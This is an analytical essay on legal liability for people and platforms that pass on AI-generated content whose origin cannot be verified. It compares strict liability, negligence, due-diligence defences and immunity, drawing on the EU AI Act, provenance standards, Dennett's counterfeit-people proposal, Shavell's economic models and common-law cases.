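# Liability for passing on AI-generated content whose origin cannot be verified

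## Relays, synthetic content and the standards of liability

People, companies and automated systems pass on AI-generated text, images, recordings and video, often with no way to tell that AI produced them. Lawyers and policymakers disagree about when those who pass on such content should be liable. Some would hold them liable in every case, some only if they were careless, and some only if they had already been told what the content was. Others would exempt them and hold liable the people who made the content or the companies that supplied the tools.

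Newspapers faced defamation suits for printing other people's lies long before computers, but convincing fakes are now cheaper to make and their origins harder to trace. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, estimate that the cost of faking a one-minute video of a person talking fell by several orders of magnitude between 2022 and 2026. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, describe a video that reaches a newsroom after passing through several accounts and platforms. A camera may have captured part of the scene, a model may have generated another part, and someone may have replaced the soundtrack. The file carries no dependable record of any of this, yet the newsroom has to decide whether to run it.

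### Relays, makers and tool providers

Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that an AI system generated or substantially altered. The US standards agency NIST uses nearly the same definition, which Baker McKenzie's *AI Safety Institute releases its first synthetic content guidance report* (2025) traces to a presidential order on AI. "Substantially" is necessarily vague, because phones now retouch photographs with AI automatically. Jia and colleagues suggest that an edit makes a picture synthetic for a given purpose if it changes what one wanted to learn from the picture. For example, cleaning up the sky does not affect a photograph's value as evidence of who was in it.

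The maker is the person who used an AI system to produce the content, and the tool provider is the company that supplied the system. A relay is a person, company or automated system that passes on content it did not make. If the relay is software, liability in practice falls on whoever runs it. Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, a set of voluntary guidelines, makes a similar division, with separate advice for those who build the technology, those who create with it, and those who distribute or publish the results. The same company can have different roles for different items. A news page that reposts a stranger's video is a relay of the video, but if it has an AI tool write the accompanying story, it is the maker of the story.

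The European Union's AI Act distinguishes "providers" of AI tools from "deployers", who use an AI system under their own authority, outside purely personal activity. Most relays are neither. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), platforms, broadcasters and others who only transmit third-party content are not deployers, so the Act's transparency duties do not apply to them. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to keep existing labels and marks in place, and it warns that other law may still apply and might, for example, require a broadcaster to label a fake made by a private person.

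The same guidelines exempt private individuals who make deepfakes (realistic AI imitations of real people, places or events) and post them on social media in a personal capacity. Under the two exemptions together, if a private person makes a fake for fun and a news page republishes it, only the tool provider has a transparency duty under the Act. However, the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

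### Signals of provenance

Provenance is the record of where content came from and how it has since changed. A provenance signal is anything in the content, or attached to it, that shows its origin. The two main kinds are signed records and watermarks.

The leading standard for signed records that travel with a file comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls them Content Credentials. A camera, editing program or image generator that supports the standard records statements about the file, such as when and where it originated, which tools changed it and whether AI took part. It also computes a hash, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file even slightly, and signs the statements and the hash with a private cryptographic key. Whoever receives the file can recompute the hash, check the signature with the matching public key, and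 look up whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers. If everything matches, the check establishes only that nobody has altered the file or the statements since the signing. A signer can sign a false statement, and C2PA itself points out that a valid record does not make the content true.

A watermark is embedded in the content itself. As Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, an encoder makes barely noticeable changes to the image or sound, and a matching decoder reads back a hidden message, usually including at least an identifier. For text, the usual method is to steer the model toward words from a secret list that keeps changing, and later to count how many words in a passage came from the list. Detection is statistical, so the decoder will sometimes miss a watermark or report one that is not there. But a watermark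 survives a lot of ordinary handling that would detach a signed record. Engineers can combine the two, so that the watermark's identifier leads back to a stored copy of the record. The European Commission expects tool providers to combine techniques because it has found no single one that meets the AI Act's standard, as the law firm Paul, Weiss reports in *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*.

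A relay that looks for both signals and finds neither has learned almost nothing about the file's origin. Most genuine files have no signed record, because using the standard is optional and most cameras and programs do not write one. Young and colleagues expect that, until the standard spreads, checks on most files will find nothing about their origin. Synthetic files also lose their signals easily. A screenshot drops the signed record, and some social media sites strip it on upload. Jia and colleagues add that a person can run a model without its watermarking component, and that one company's decoder may not recognise another company's mark.

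The marking rules also have gaps. The EU's code of practice on marking exempts very short text from watermarking, according to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label*. Providers whose tools were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, so plenty of older output is in circulation that nobody had to mark.

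A missing provenance record would be evidence of fakery only if nearly all genuine content carried one. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that this would require makers of both real and synthetic content to attach records, sites everywhere to preserve them, and nobody to try to cheat. C2PA does not want a missing record read as a sign of fakery. It answers the question "Should I distrust media without Content Credentials?" with "Maybe", and explains that it does not want to create a second class of media. One reason to take that concern seriously is that the first footage to look suspect would be the kind Young and colleagues describe, filmed by citizens who record human rights abuses with whatever device they have.

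### What a relay might answer for

If the newsroom runs the doubtful video and it turns out to be synthetic, people who argue about whether the newsroom should be liable often have different wrongs in mind: the harm the video does, the missing label, or the act of passing it on itself.

Harm is the most familiar ground for a claim. The video might defame someone, help a fraudster, or show a person in a sexual scene that never happened. The laws against these things mostly predate AI and mostly do not depend on it. The law professor Gregory Dickinson makes this point ("Fraud is still fraud") in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which argues against writing new statutes for each new technology.

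Liability depends heavily on what the relay was mistaken about. In defamation, the important mistake is about whether the statement is true. Synthetic origin is only a clue to that, since a genuine clip with a false caption can be just as defamatory. Fraud generally requires an intent to deceive, so the victim of an unwitting relay would have to argue that the relay was careless instead. With sexual images, believing the picture was genuine does not help the relay, because passing on a real one without the person's consent would have been just as wrong. Labelling the image "AI-generated" would not cure the wrong either, since, as Jia and colleagues observe, misuse of someone's identity can do harm even when nobody is fooled.

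Failure to label is a different sort of wrong, because it is complete without a victim. The AI Act requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, and fines for breaking its transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Most labelling schemes address the person who made or uploaded the content, as *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) points out. For relays, a lot depends on which duty a legislator has in mind:

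- A duty to find out whether an item is synthetic and label it accordingly presupposes that the relay can find out. Draft rules that India published in 2025 went in this direction. They would have made large social platforms ask users whether an upload was synthetic and then use technical measures to verify the answer.
- A duty to leave existing labels and records alone needs no detective work. Chinese rules already forbid organisations and individuals to delete, alter or conceal the labels on synthetic content. From January 2027 a Californian law will require large platforms to keep provenance data where that is technically feasible, and to show it to users.

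A label can also help with a later claim for harm. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of misinformation laws, argues that requiring creators and platforms to disclose their part in producing content should, at least in theory, make it easier to work out who was responsible for any harm. This works less well across borders, because countries divide the duties differently among tool providers, platforms and publishers, and *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) notes that forwarding content from one country to another routinely strips its metadata.

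Finally, a legislator could prohibit passing on synthetic content whether or not anyone came to harm. The usual model is the law on counterfeit money, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted to extend to AI imitations of people. The argument about ignorance is fiercest under this kind of rule, because the content's synthetic origin is the only fact that makes passing it on wrong, and a relay may not have known it.

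The case for holding relays liable without proof of fault also depends on the sanction. Damages go to the person who suffered and rise with the loss, so one can defend them as a way of deciding who pays, without calling the relay a wrongdoer. A relay can also insure against them. A fine goes to the state and need not match any loss. Prison is usually for people who did something blameworthy, and courts demand more before they impose it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that in the UK, carelessness becomes a crime only if it shows "such disregard for the life and safety of others" that it deserves punishment. So a person can consistently want relays to pay damages without proof of fault and strongly oppose jailing them on the same terms.

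### The standards, from strict liability to immunity

Strict liability requires no proof of intent or carelessness and allows no defence of reasonable mistake. In a claim over harm, the relay is liable if the victim shows that it passed the item on and that the harm followed, however carefully it checked the item. The victim still needs a valid claim, so a true statement is not defamatory even under strict liability.

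Negligence is liability for failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* sets out the parts of the claim in UK law as a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm and loss as a result. The duty is owed to people one could foresee injuring. A relay that reasonably believed an item was genuine has not breached the duty, and this is the reasonable-mistake defence. Legislators can require the victim to prove that the relay was careless, or they can presume liability and let the relay prove that its mistake was reasonable. Who bears the burden of proof will decide cases in which nobody recorded what the relay checked.

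A safe harbour is a variation on this. Anyone who has taken specified steps is not liable, so the court checks whether those steps were taken and does not have to judge what was reasonable. The EU's code of practice comes close to a safe harbour for the tool providers and deployers who sign it, since they can rely on it to demonstrate that they comply. It does not help a relay that is neither a provider nor a deployer.

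Recklessness is a more lenient standard, under which the relay is liable only if it saw a serious risk and went ahead anyway. Knowledge-based liability is more lenient still. It begins only when the relay knows what the content is or somebody has told it, and until then the relay has no duty to check. The relevant knowledge may be that the item is synthetic or that it is unlawful, and an item can be one without being the other. Legislators also have to decide what counts as notice and how quickly the relay must act on it. Immunity is the most lenient option. The relay is not liable, and the victim has to pursue the maker, who may be anonymous, or the tool provider.

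Dickinson recounts that American defamation law historically held publishers strictly liable, whereas courts now require something between negligence and recklessness. Dickinson adds that a publisher can also become liable by continuing to publish once it is aware of the problem.

These standards differ most when no reasonable check would have caught the fake. Strict liability puts the loss on the relay. Under all the other standards, the victim bears it unless they can recover it from the maker or the tool provider.

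### An example in numbers

Suppose a news page earns $4 on each unverified item it relays. If one item in 100 is synthetic, and each synthetic item does $500 of harm to somebody outside the business, the expected harm is 0.01 × $500 = $5 an item, $1 more than the page earns. At 10,000 items a month, the page earns $40,000 and the synthetic items do $50,000 of harm.

The page could also pay to have each item checked. At $1 an item, this would cost $10,000 a month. The check catches 60% of synthetic items, so it would miss 40 of the 100 in a typical month.

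These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Real harm would not come in equal amounts of $500. Most fakes on such a page would probably do little harm, and an occasional one would ruin someone. The $4 is only what the page earns and leaves out whatever readers gain from the 9,900 genuine items. The example also leaves out the genuine items that a real check would flag by mistake.

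## The case for strict liability

The news page in the example causes harm greater than its earnings. Strict liability would make the page pay for that harm, and economists have a fairly simple argument for doing so. But the best-known demand that people be held accountable for passing on AI fakes came from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was worried about a much larger harm and wanted a much harsher remedy than damages.

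### Dennett's proposal

In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, published in The Atlantic on 16 May 2023, Dennett (2023) began with counterfeit money. Societies have always treated counterfeiting as a very serious crime, he wrote, because it undermines the trust they depend on. AI now lets anybody make "counterfeit people", artificial characters that can pass for real ones online. Dennett wanted the law to forbid both making and "passing along" counterfeit people, with extremely severe penalties for either.

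Counterfeit people are a narrower category than synthetic content. A chatbot that poses as a human is a counterfeit person, and so presumably is a cloned voice on the telephone or a deepfake of a politician, but an AI-generated photograph of a flood is not. Someone who accepted everything in the essay would still have to decide how to treat much of the synthetic material that a news page relays.

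Dennett argued that people, even experts, cannot help treating anything that talks sensibly as a person. He feared that whoever controls convincing fake people could hold the public's attention, play on its fears and persuade it to accept policies that make it even easier to manipulate. Democracy needs the informed consent of the governed, and Dennett thought it might not survive such manipulation.

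Dennett's model for enforcement was the EURion Constellation, a pattern on banknotes that scanners recognise and refuse to copy. AI output would carry a similar watermark, and phones, computers and televisions would have software that interrupted a fake with a warning. "Bad actors" could expect "horrific penalties" for disabling the watermarks, or for passing on products that had "already been stripped somehow of their watermarks". AI companies such as Google and OpenAI would be liable for any misuse of their products, and of whatever those products produced. Their major executives and technicians would risk life in prison and billions in restitution. Dennett supported strict liability laws, "removing the need to prove either negligence or evil intent", because they would keep these people "on their toes".

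"Them" most naturally means the executives and technicians, and Dennett never says whether someone who unknowingly passes on AI-generated content would be liable too. His opening demand to outlaw "passing along" has no exception for such people, and "stripped somehow" would cover someone who had no part in removing the watermark. But "bad actors" is an odd description of someone who was fooled, and the essay's subtitle applies liability to companies that use AI to generate fake people. Dennett most likely had people who knowingly pass on such content in mind and did not think about the others. Anyone who cites the essay in support of strict liability for everyone who passes it on is extending his argument.

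The gap would matter less if, as Dennett hoped, nearly all AI output carried a durable watermark and every device warned of it. Few who passed on AI-generated content could then remain unaware of its origin for long. Without such a system, anyone who receives an unmarked file cannot tell whether somebody removed a watermark or the file never had one.

### Marcus's revival and Dennett's critics

Three years later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took up the proposal again in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans* (2026). Dennett had sent him the manuscript the night before Marcus testified to the US Senate in May 2023. By 2026, Marcus wrote, anyone's appearance could be faked for almost nothing. He described a friend of a friend in Canada who had lost hundreds of thousands of dollars to a deepfaked video of Mark Carney. He also mentioned OpenClaw, an AI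 agent that could telephone people and pretend to be human.

Marcus wants federal laws against presenting machine output as human. Chatbots could not use the first person, and nobody could deepfake a living person's voice or image without express consent, except in cases such as obvious parody. He quotes Dennett's ban on "passing along" with approval, but does not say what someone who passes content on would have to know before they broke the law. His consent condition would make compliance harder, because someone who correctly identifies a clip as AI-generated still cannot tell from the clip whether the person in it agreed. The parody exception would also be hard to apply, since a parody that is obvious on a comedian's own page may stop being obvious when it is reposted without its caption.

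Dennett's critics mostly criticized his comparison with money. In *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023), the philosopher Eric Schliesser doubts that counterfeit money did society much harm, though it hurt the sovereign, who needed to pay salaries and collect taxes in a currency he controlled. Where gold and silver coins were scarce, forgeries sometimes helped trade. When sovereignty shifted to parliaments in the nineteenth century, forgery stopped being a capital crime, and other penalties fell over time. Schliesser suspects that a pluralist mass society can tolerate more counterfeiting than a king can. He is less concerned about strict liability, which is already common in product liability and other areas of tort law. He fears that people will overreact to the risk of deception and create a surveillance society.

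John Danaher, on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, draws on a distinction that Tim Worstall made in a comment on Schliesser's post. Some counterfeiters made coins from cheap metal, which destroyed confidence in the currency, while others made good coins outside the royal mint, which deprived the king of his cut. Kings punished both harshly and often debased the currency themselves, so the severity of the penalties is poor evidence of how much forgery damaged public trust.

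A ban on passing on synthetic content would cover both an AI-generated illustration of a real event and a fabricated video of something that never happened. Strict liability for harm would normally cover only the video, because its content is false.

Danaher also wonders whether some of the alarm comes from educated professionals who fear losing their advantage to people with AI tools, though he concedes that this doesn't answer Dennett's worries about manipulation. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, philosophers argued over whether Dennett's own theory of mind allows for a distinction between real and counterfeit people. One reply was that Dennett never equated being a person with just having beliefs and desires. Neither dispute makes much difference to liability, because someone who sends money to a cloned voice has lost it whichever theory of mind is right.

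### How the law treats counterfeit money

American law on counterfeit notes is more lenient toward people who pass them unknowingly than Dennett's essay might suggest. Under section 472 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, passing a counterfeit note is a crime only if the person does it "with intent to defraud", and the maximum sentence is 20 years. A shopkeeper who unknowingly gives out a fake $20 note in change commits no crime. Section 471 requires the same intent for forgery, and section 473, on dealing in counterfeits, requires intent that they be used as genuine.

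Section 474 has the strictest wording. It makes it a felony to print, photograph or sell a likeness of US securities without official permission, and that clause does not mention an intent to defraud. So the closest thing to strict liability in these sections applies mainly to people who produce copies, which fits the reading that Dennett wanted strict liability for AI companies.

Someone who innocently accepts a counterfeit banknote bears the loss. According to the Federal Reserve's *How do I determine if a banknote is genuine?*, nobody can exchange a counterfeit note for a genuine one. Banks also bear the loss. The Federal Reserve Banks' *Handling Counterfeit Currency* explains that if a Reserve Bank finds a counterfeit in a bank's deposit, it sends the note to the Secret Service and charges the bank's account for the difference. Recovering the loss from whoever supplied the note is difficult.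 If a customer discovers a fake after leaving the bank, the customer can say that the bank supplied it, and the bank can say that the customer got it elsewhere. The OCC, which regulates national banks, calls this "a factual dispute".

The law therefore punishes people for passing a counterfeit only if they meant to defraud, and leaves the loss with whoever is holding the note, even if they were not careless. No one blames a shopkeeper left with a fake $20 note, but the shopkeeper still loses the money and has a reason to check the next note more carefully. A defender of strict liability for relays can adopt the same division, with prison only for those who intend to deceive and financial liability for other relays.

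The comparison with counterfeit notes fails, however, on who bears the loss. The last person fooled by a counterfeit note bears it, while customers who innocently spent the note earlier received full value and usually pay nothing. The news page is like one of those earlier customers. It has passed on the fake and kept its $4, and the loss has fallen on a reader or on the person the video defames. Strict liability has to move that loss back to the page, which rarely happens with banknotes because so few people can prove where a note came from.

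The holder of a fake $20 note also loses only $20, whereas one video can do almost any amount of harm. A cashier can check a note's watermark and security thread in seconds, but most genuine videos have no such features to check. The rules on counterfeit money show that a legal system can let a loss fall on a blameless person without calling that person a criminal, but they don't show why the loss should move from the victim to the person who passed on the video.

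### Care and activity

The best argument for strict liability is economic. Steven Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared the two rules by the incentives they give people to reduce accidents. People who impose a risk on others decide how careful to be, which Shavell calls the level of care, and how much of the risky activity to do, which he calls the level of activity. His main example is driving. Even careful drivers occasionally hit pedestrians, so every extra mile adds some expected harm.

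Under negligence, a driver who takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that happen anyway, and so will drive even on a whim. Under strict liability, the driver pays for every accident, and so makes a trip only if it is worth more than the harm it can be expected to cause. Strict liability also raises taxi fares to cover the expected accidents, so people take fewer taxis.

In symbols, let *x* be the level of care, *y* the level of activity, and *l*(*x*) the expected harm from each unit of activity. Let *a*(*x*, *y*) be what the activity is worth to the person doing it, after the cost of taking care. The net benefit to society is then

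*W* = *a*(*x*, *y*) − *y* · *l*(*x*)

Someone who is strictly liable pays *y* · *l*(*x*) in damages and is left with exactly *W*, so the choice that is best for them is also best for society. Under negligence, someone who takes due care, *d*, keeps all of *a*(*d*, *y*). They will expand the activity until one more unit is worth nothing to them, but they should stop when it is worth only *l*(*d*), the harm it does. Shavell concludes that if injurers and victims are strangers, and only the injurers can reduce the risk, strict liability is efficient, negligence comes second, and no liability is worst.

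For a relay, care means checking items, and activity means the number of unverified items it passes on. Whether the victims of a fake resemble pedestrians or customers depends on the kind of harm. A person defamed by a video usually has no dealings with the page that ran it, and so resembles a pedestrian. A reader who falls for a scam on the page is more like a customer. Shavell finds that negligence works as well as strict liability for customers who judge the risk correctly, because they allow for it themselves. If readers knew that one item in 100 was fake, they would trust the page that much less. If they underestimate the share of fakes, strict liability works better.

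Shavell proves that when victims can also protect themselves, no liability rule can make both sides behave efficiently, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. Strict liability is still the better rule if restraining the injurers' activity matters more than restraining the victims'. A woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image could have protected herself only by never letting anyone photograph her, whereas someone who sends money because of a video could have made a phone call first. The argument for strict liability is therefore stronger for defamation and sexual images than for fraud.

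Shavell's result also assumes that courts in negligence cases consider only how careful someone was, not how much of the activity they engaged in. If a court were willing to say that nobody should post unverified videos at all, negligence could have the same effect as strict liability. Shavell points out that courts can also partly compensate by demanding extra care, which makes the activity less attractive, but this only helps if there is some form of care to demand.

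Existing doctrine is another obstacle. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) writes that courts generally impose strict liability only on activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, and argues that the second condition is a mistake. Forwarding videos is very common, so that condition alone would exempt people who relay content. Even if courts dropped it, they would have to decide whether relaying is dangerous enough. A single repost is almost always harmless, but ten thousand unverified posts a month from the same page may be dangerous enough.

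### The news page with no check available

Now suppose that nobody can check the news page's items at any price, and the other figures stay the same: one item in 100 is fake, each fake causes $500 of harm, and every item earns $4.

Under strict liability, the page would earn $4 on each item and pay an average of $5 in damages. It would lose $10,000 a month on 10,000 items, so it stops posting unverified material. Under negligence, if the court does not regard posting such material as careless in itself, the page pays no damages and keeps earning $40,000 a month while its victims lose $50,000. Strict liability therefore leaves the page and its victims $10,000 a month better off in total.

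Under strict liability, a page that earns $4 an item and pays $500 in damages for each fake would break even if 0.8% of its items were fake. A page with better sources, on which one item in 200 is fake, would pay an average of $2.50 an item in damages, keep $1.50 and carry on, with its victims compensated. The court does not need any of these figures, because each page can work out for itself whether it can afford to continue. To get the same result under negligence, a court would have to estimate how many of the page's items were fake, how much harm they did and what the posts were worth.

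The calculation still ignores what readers gain from the genuine items, and strict liability would give the page no reason to count that either. It also leaves out the harm that worried Dennett, a general loss of trust. That loss falls on no one in particular, so nobody can sue for it, and damages would be too low if the harm is real. Shavell mentions that a tax on the activity could correct the activity level under negligence, and a tax could in principle also account for this kind of harm. But taxing every unverified post would raise serious free-speech problems.

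### Learning about risk

A page that cannot check individual items may still be able to find out which of its sources are bad. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied whether liability gives people enough reason to seek such information. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarise the answer. Strict liability leads people to acquire the socially optimal amount of information. Under negligence, the amount they acquire depends on the details of the rule, such as whether liability depends on the decision to become informed as well as on the care taken. Shavell and Louis Kaplow argued in related work that negligence can even make people spend too much on information, because anyone who meets the standard avoids liability.

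Suppose the page's 10,000 items come in equal numbers from two feeds. In the first feed 1.8% of the items are fake, and in the second 0.2%, so the average is still one in 100. The page's operator does not know which feed is which. The expected harm is $9 an item in the first feed and $1 in the second.

Under strict liability the page, knowing only the average, would drop both feeds. If it could identify the good one, it would keep that feed and make $3 on each of 5,000 items, or $15,000 a month. It would therefore pay up to that much each month to find out, which is also what the information is worth to the page and its victims together. Under negligence, if the court asks only whether the page could have checked the individual item, the page earns $4 on items from either feed and would pay nothing to learn which is worse. A court could fix this by treating failure to investigate one's sources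 as careless, but it would then have to decide how much investigation is enough. Strict liability leaves that decision to the page.

Both of Shavell's results assume that people are risk-neutral, and the 1992 result also assumes that they are uninsured. Small relays are unlikely to be neutral about a risk that could ruin them, and some will be insured.

### Proof, insurance and contracts

Strict liability is also easier to enforce. To prove negligence, a victim has to find out what the relay knew, which checks were available, what they cost and which of them the relay skipped. The relay holds most of that evidence, and few people would pay a lawyer to go through it over $500. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove any of this. Each case is cheaper, but more victims will bring one, so the total cost to the courts could rise or fall. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*,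 lists administrative expense as a separate consideration from incentives when comparing liability rules, and the 1980 model leaves it out.

Under strict liability, the victim must still prove that the relay's post caused the harm, and this will often be the difficult part. If 40 pages ran the same clip in one afternoon, each can argue that the other 39 caused the damage.

Insurance partly answers the objection that strict liability would ruin relays through bad luck. Shavell (1982), in *On Liability and Insurance*, found that strict liability and negligence both create incentives to take care but differ in who bears the risk, and that insurance markets narrow this difference. An insured page pays a regular premium and survives an occasional large claim. But an insurer that expects to pay out $5 an item will charge at least $5 an item, and a page that earns $4 an item cannot afford that,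 so insurance does not keep a relay in business when it causes more harm than it earns.

Dennett hoped that insurers would push AI companies to make their products easy to recognise, and insurers might similarly encourage relays to use traceable sources by charging them less if they do. This requires the insurer to see what the relay is doing, and even then, Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can weaken the incentive to learn. Suppose a page has a single feed, which could be good or bad. While nobody knows which it is, the page can insure at the average price. If it investigates and finds that the feed is bad, it has to pay a higher price. This risk can give the information a negative value to the page. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research which found that American doctors rarely pay malpractice claims out of their own pockets, and that outside directors of companies had to pay personally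 in only thirteen cases in twenty-five years. They add that insurers usually reset premiums each year, so a bad record still costs something.

A relay can also pass the loss back to its suppliers by contract. If it has to pay whether or not it was careless, it will want its suppliers to guarantee their material and reimburse it for any fakes. An agency that gives such a guarantee will want one from its freelancers, and eventually the loss reaches someone who knows whether the material is genuine. Victims cannot arrange this themselves because, as Shavell observed in 1980, it would be very difficult for each potential injurer to contract with every potential victim in advance. The relay is a convenient first payer because victims can find it and it may be able to trace the source.

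Suppose an agency that knows its camera crews offers to guarantee its items for $2 each. The strictly liable page would accept, since it would make $2 on a guaranteed item and lose $1 on an unguaranteed one. Under negligence, a page with no way to check an item's origin would have no reason to spend the $2.

The argument from contracts assumes an identifiable supplier with enough money to honor a guarantee. Someone who posts anonymously will not guarantee anything, and a person who forwards a clip to relatives has no contract with whoever sent it to them. The argument therefore supports strict liability much better for businesses that buy or license content than for everyone who shares content.

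### Relays that cannot pay

The argument so far assumes that victims sue and relays pay. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) treats this assumption as the main weakness of liability, because people take less care if their victims may not sue or if they could not pay full damages. The news page's expected bill is $5 an item only if every victim collects. If fewer than four in five do, the bill drops below $4 and the page goes back to posting. Four in five looks optimistic when fakes pass through dozens of accounts and victims may never learn who relayed them.

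Courts could make up for claims that are never brought by awarding more than the loss, but this does not deter a relay that cannot pay the award. If 99 fakes in 100 do no harm and the hundredth does $50,000, the average harm is still $500 a fake, and a page that relays 10,000 items a month can expect one such loss a month. If its owner withdraws the profits and leaves only $20,000 in the business, a victim can recover at most $20,000. That is $2 for each item relayed that month, and the page makes $4 an item, so it keeps operating. After a large loss, the owner can close the page and start another under a new name.

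Dennett's threat of prison would frighten an owner like that more than damages would. But the law of counterfeit money, which he takes as his model, punishes people for passing fakes only if they intended to defraud. Shavell's answer in 1984 was to combine liability with safety regulation. Regulation has its own weakness, because regulators know too little about the risks, but the two together generally do better than either alone. For relays, that might mean compulsory insurance above a certain size, as many countries require of drivers. The professional page would then have to buy insurance or close, though a page run anonymously from abroad would probably do neither.

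## The case for a reasonable-mistake defence

Strict liability's advantage was clearest in the example where nobody could check anything. But most relays can check something, even if only by looking for a signed record or telephoning whoever sent the clip. Supporters of a reasonable-mistake defence would hold only careless relays liable. A relay with good grounds for thinking a clip genuine would owe nothing, even if the clip was synthetic and ruined somebody.

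Supporters of the defence can accept Shavell's proofs. They argue that where useful checks exist, liability for carelessness makes relays just as careful as strict liability does, but doesn't require careful relays to pay damages that would force some of them to close. How much better this is depends on how much readers would lose if those relays closed, and on how much harm the checks would miss, which victims would have to bear without compensation.

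### An unlicensed driver and a polluted creek

The best-known statement of the defence comes from a traffic case, the High Court of Australia's *Proudman v. Dayman* (1941). Annie Proudman let an unlicensed man drive a car, which was an offence under a South Australian statute. She said she had believed he was licensed. Justice Dixon held that the prosecution did not have to prove she knew he was unlicensed. But he added that, as a general rule, an honest and reasonable belief in facts that would make an act innocent excuses what would otherwise be an offence.

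The defence requires an actual belief and reasonable grounds for it, and Proudman failed to establish either. One judge of South Australia's Supreme Court accepted her reasons and set aside her conviction, but the Full Court found them unconvincing, as the magistrate had, and restored the conviction. Justice Rich wrote, "If she did not know she did not inquire", and Dixon doubted that she had thought about the licence at all.

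Many people who pass on AI-generated content would fail in the same way. Most people who forward a video probably never consider whether AI made it, so they have no belief, reasonable or otherwise, on which to base the defence. Dixon's rule protects only someone who considered the question and had grounds for the answer.

Only Dixon endorsed the defence in Proudman v Dayman. Rich left the point open, and McTiernan would have convicted Proudman even if her belief had been reasonable, because the legislature could have written an exception but had not. Dixon himself called the presumption in favour of the defence "but a weak one" for regulatory offences on matters such as health and safety. A legislature that bans passing on synthetic content and wants to protect reasonable mistakes would be wise to write the protection into the statute.

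Canada's courts built a general doctrine on Dixon's remarks. The city of Sault Ste. Marie, in Ontario, had hired a company to dispose of its refuse. The company piled it up beside a creek, over some springs that fed the creek, and polluted the water. A court convicted the company, and prosecutors then charged the city, which had taken no part in running the site. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), Justice Dickson objected that judges had too often seen a choice between two extremes, proof of a guilty mind and no defence at all. He sorted offences into three classes:

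- For true crimes, the prosecution must prove intention, knowledge or recklessness.
- For "strict liability" offences, the prosecution proves only the act. The accused can then escape by proving that it took all reasonable care, or that it reasonably believed in facts that would have made the act innocent. This is the defence of due diligence.
- For "absolute liability" offences, the accused is guilty however careful it was.

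Offences that protect public welfare, such as those on pollution or impure food, are "strict" unless the legislature has made clear that they are absolute. The court ordered a new trial because the city had not yet presented evidence that it had taken care.

Canadian "strict liability" allows the reasonable-mistake defence, so it is much weaker than strict liability in Shavell's sense, which Canadians call "absolute liability". A Canadian lawyer who recommends "strict liability" for relays may only mean that relays should have to prove they were careful.

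In *R. v. Hickey*, a speeding case that Dickson discussed, the outcome depended on how the offence was classified. Hickey believed he was within the limit because of his speedometer, which a police test found to be faulty. One Ontario court accepted the defence, but a higher court restored the conviction because it regarded speeding as an absolute offence. A newsroom whose detection tool wrongly passes a fake is in much the same position as Hickey.

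Dickson also doubted the main practical argument for absolute liability, that it makes people more careful. He saw no evidence for this, and asked whether someone who already takes every reasonable precaution would take more if those precautions were no defence. In Shavell's model they would not, because the extra precautions cost more than the harm they prevent. But Dickson's question is only about care, while Shavell's case for strict liability rests on how much of an activity people do. For example, a driver who is already as careful as is reasonable can still reduce the risk by driving less.

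Under the judgment, an accused organisation has to show that the people who direct it set up a proper system to prevent the offence and took reasonable steps to make it work. A news page that relays 10,000 items a month would therefore describe its procedures for choosing sources and checking items, and nobody would expect its owner to have watched every video. Dickson also thought that responsibility should depend on control. A householder who pays for rubbish collection would probably not be liable if the collector dumped the rubbish in a river, but a large company that hands its industrial waste to a small, inexperienced contractor probably would be. By the same reasoning, a company that buys thousands of clips from a supplier it knows nothing about has less excuse than someone who reposts a single clip.

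### Who has to prove what

Dickson put the burden of proving due diligence on the accused, on the balance of probabilities, because usually only the accused knows what they did to avoid the offence. This reasoning applies with some force to people who pass on content. A victim cannot see whether the person running a page searched for an earlier copy of a video or telephoned the uploader, but that person can keep a record of both.

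Dixon was less sure. He thought the defendant had to establish the mistake "in the first place", but that the burden might not finally rest on the defendant if the court remained in doubt. The Canadian rule also met resistance from the Ontario Court of Appeal, which held that making the accused prove due diligence violated the presumption of innocence, according to Kehoe in *Ellis Don and Strict Liability for Provincial Offences*. Canada's Supreme Court later upheld the reversed burden in the *Wholesale Travel* case, which Robert (1993) examines critically in *Les défis du droit pénal de l'environnement*.

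The Australian and Canadian cases were both prosecutions. The presumption of innocence does not apply to claims for damages, so legislators can reverse the burden of proof more easily there. That would answer much of the complaint that negligence is too expensive to prove. A victim with a $500 loss would show that the page posted the fake and that the harm followed, and the page's operator would have to produce records of its checks. The victim might still have to argue about whether those checks were good enough.

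Causation would remain a problem. Suppose a page's owner admits to checking nothing but says a check would have missed this particular fake anyway. In an ordinary civil case, the victim has to show that the check would more likely than not have caught it. If the check catches 60% of fakes, every victim can show this, and the owner pays for all of them. If it catches 40%, no victim can, and the owner pays for none, although the check would have spared 40 victims in every 100. Reversing the burden of proof does not help these victims, because the owner can show that the check would probably have failed.

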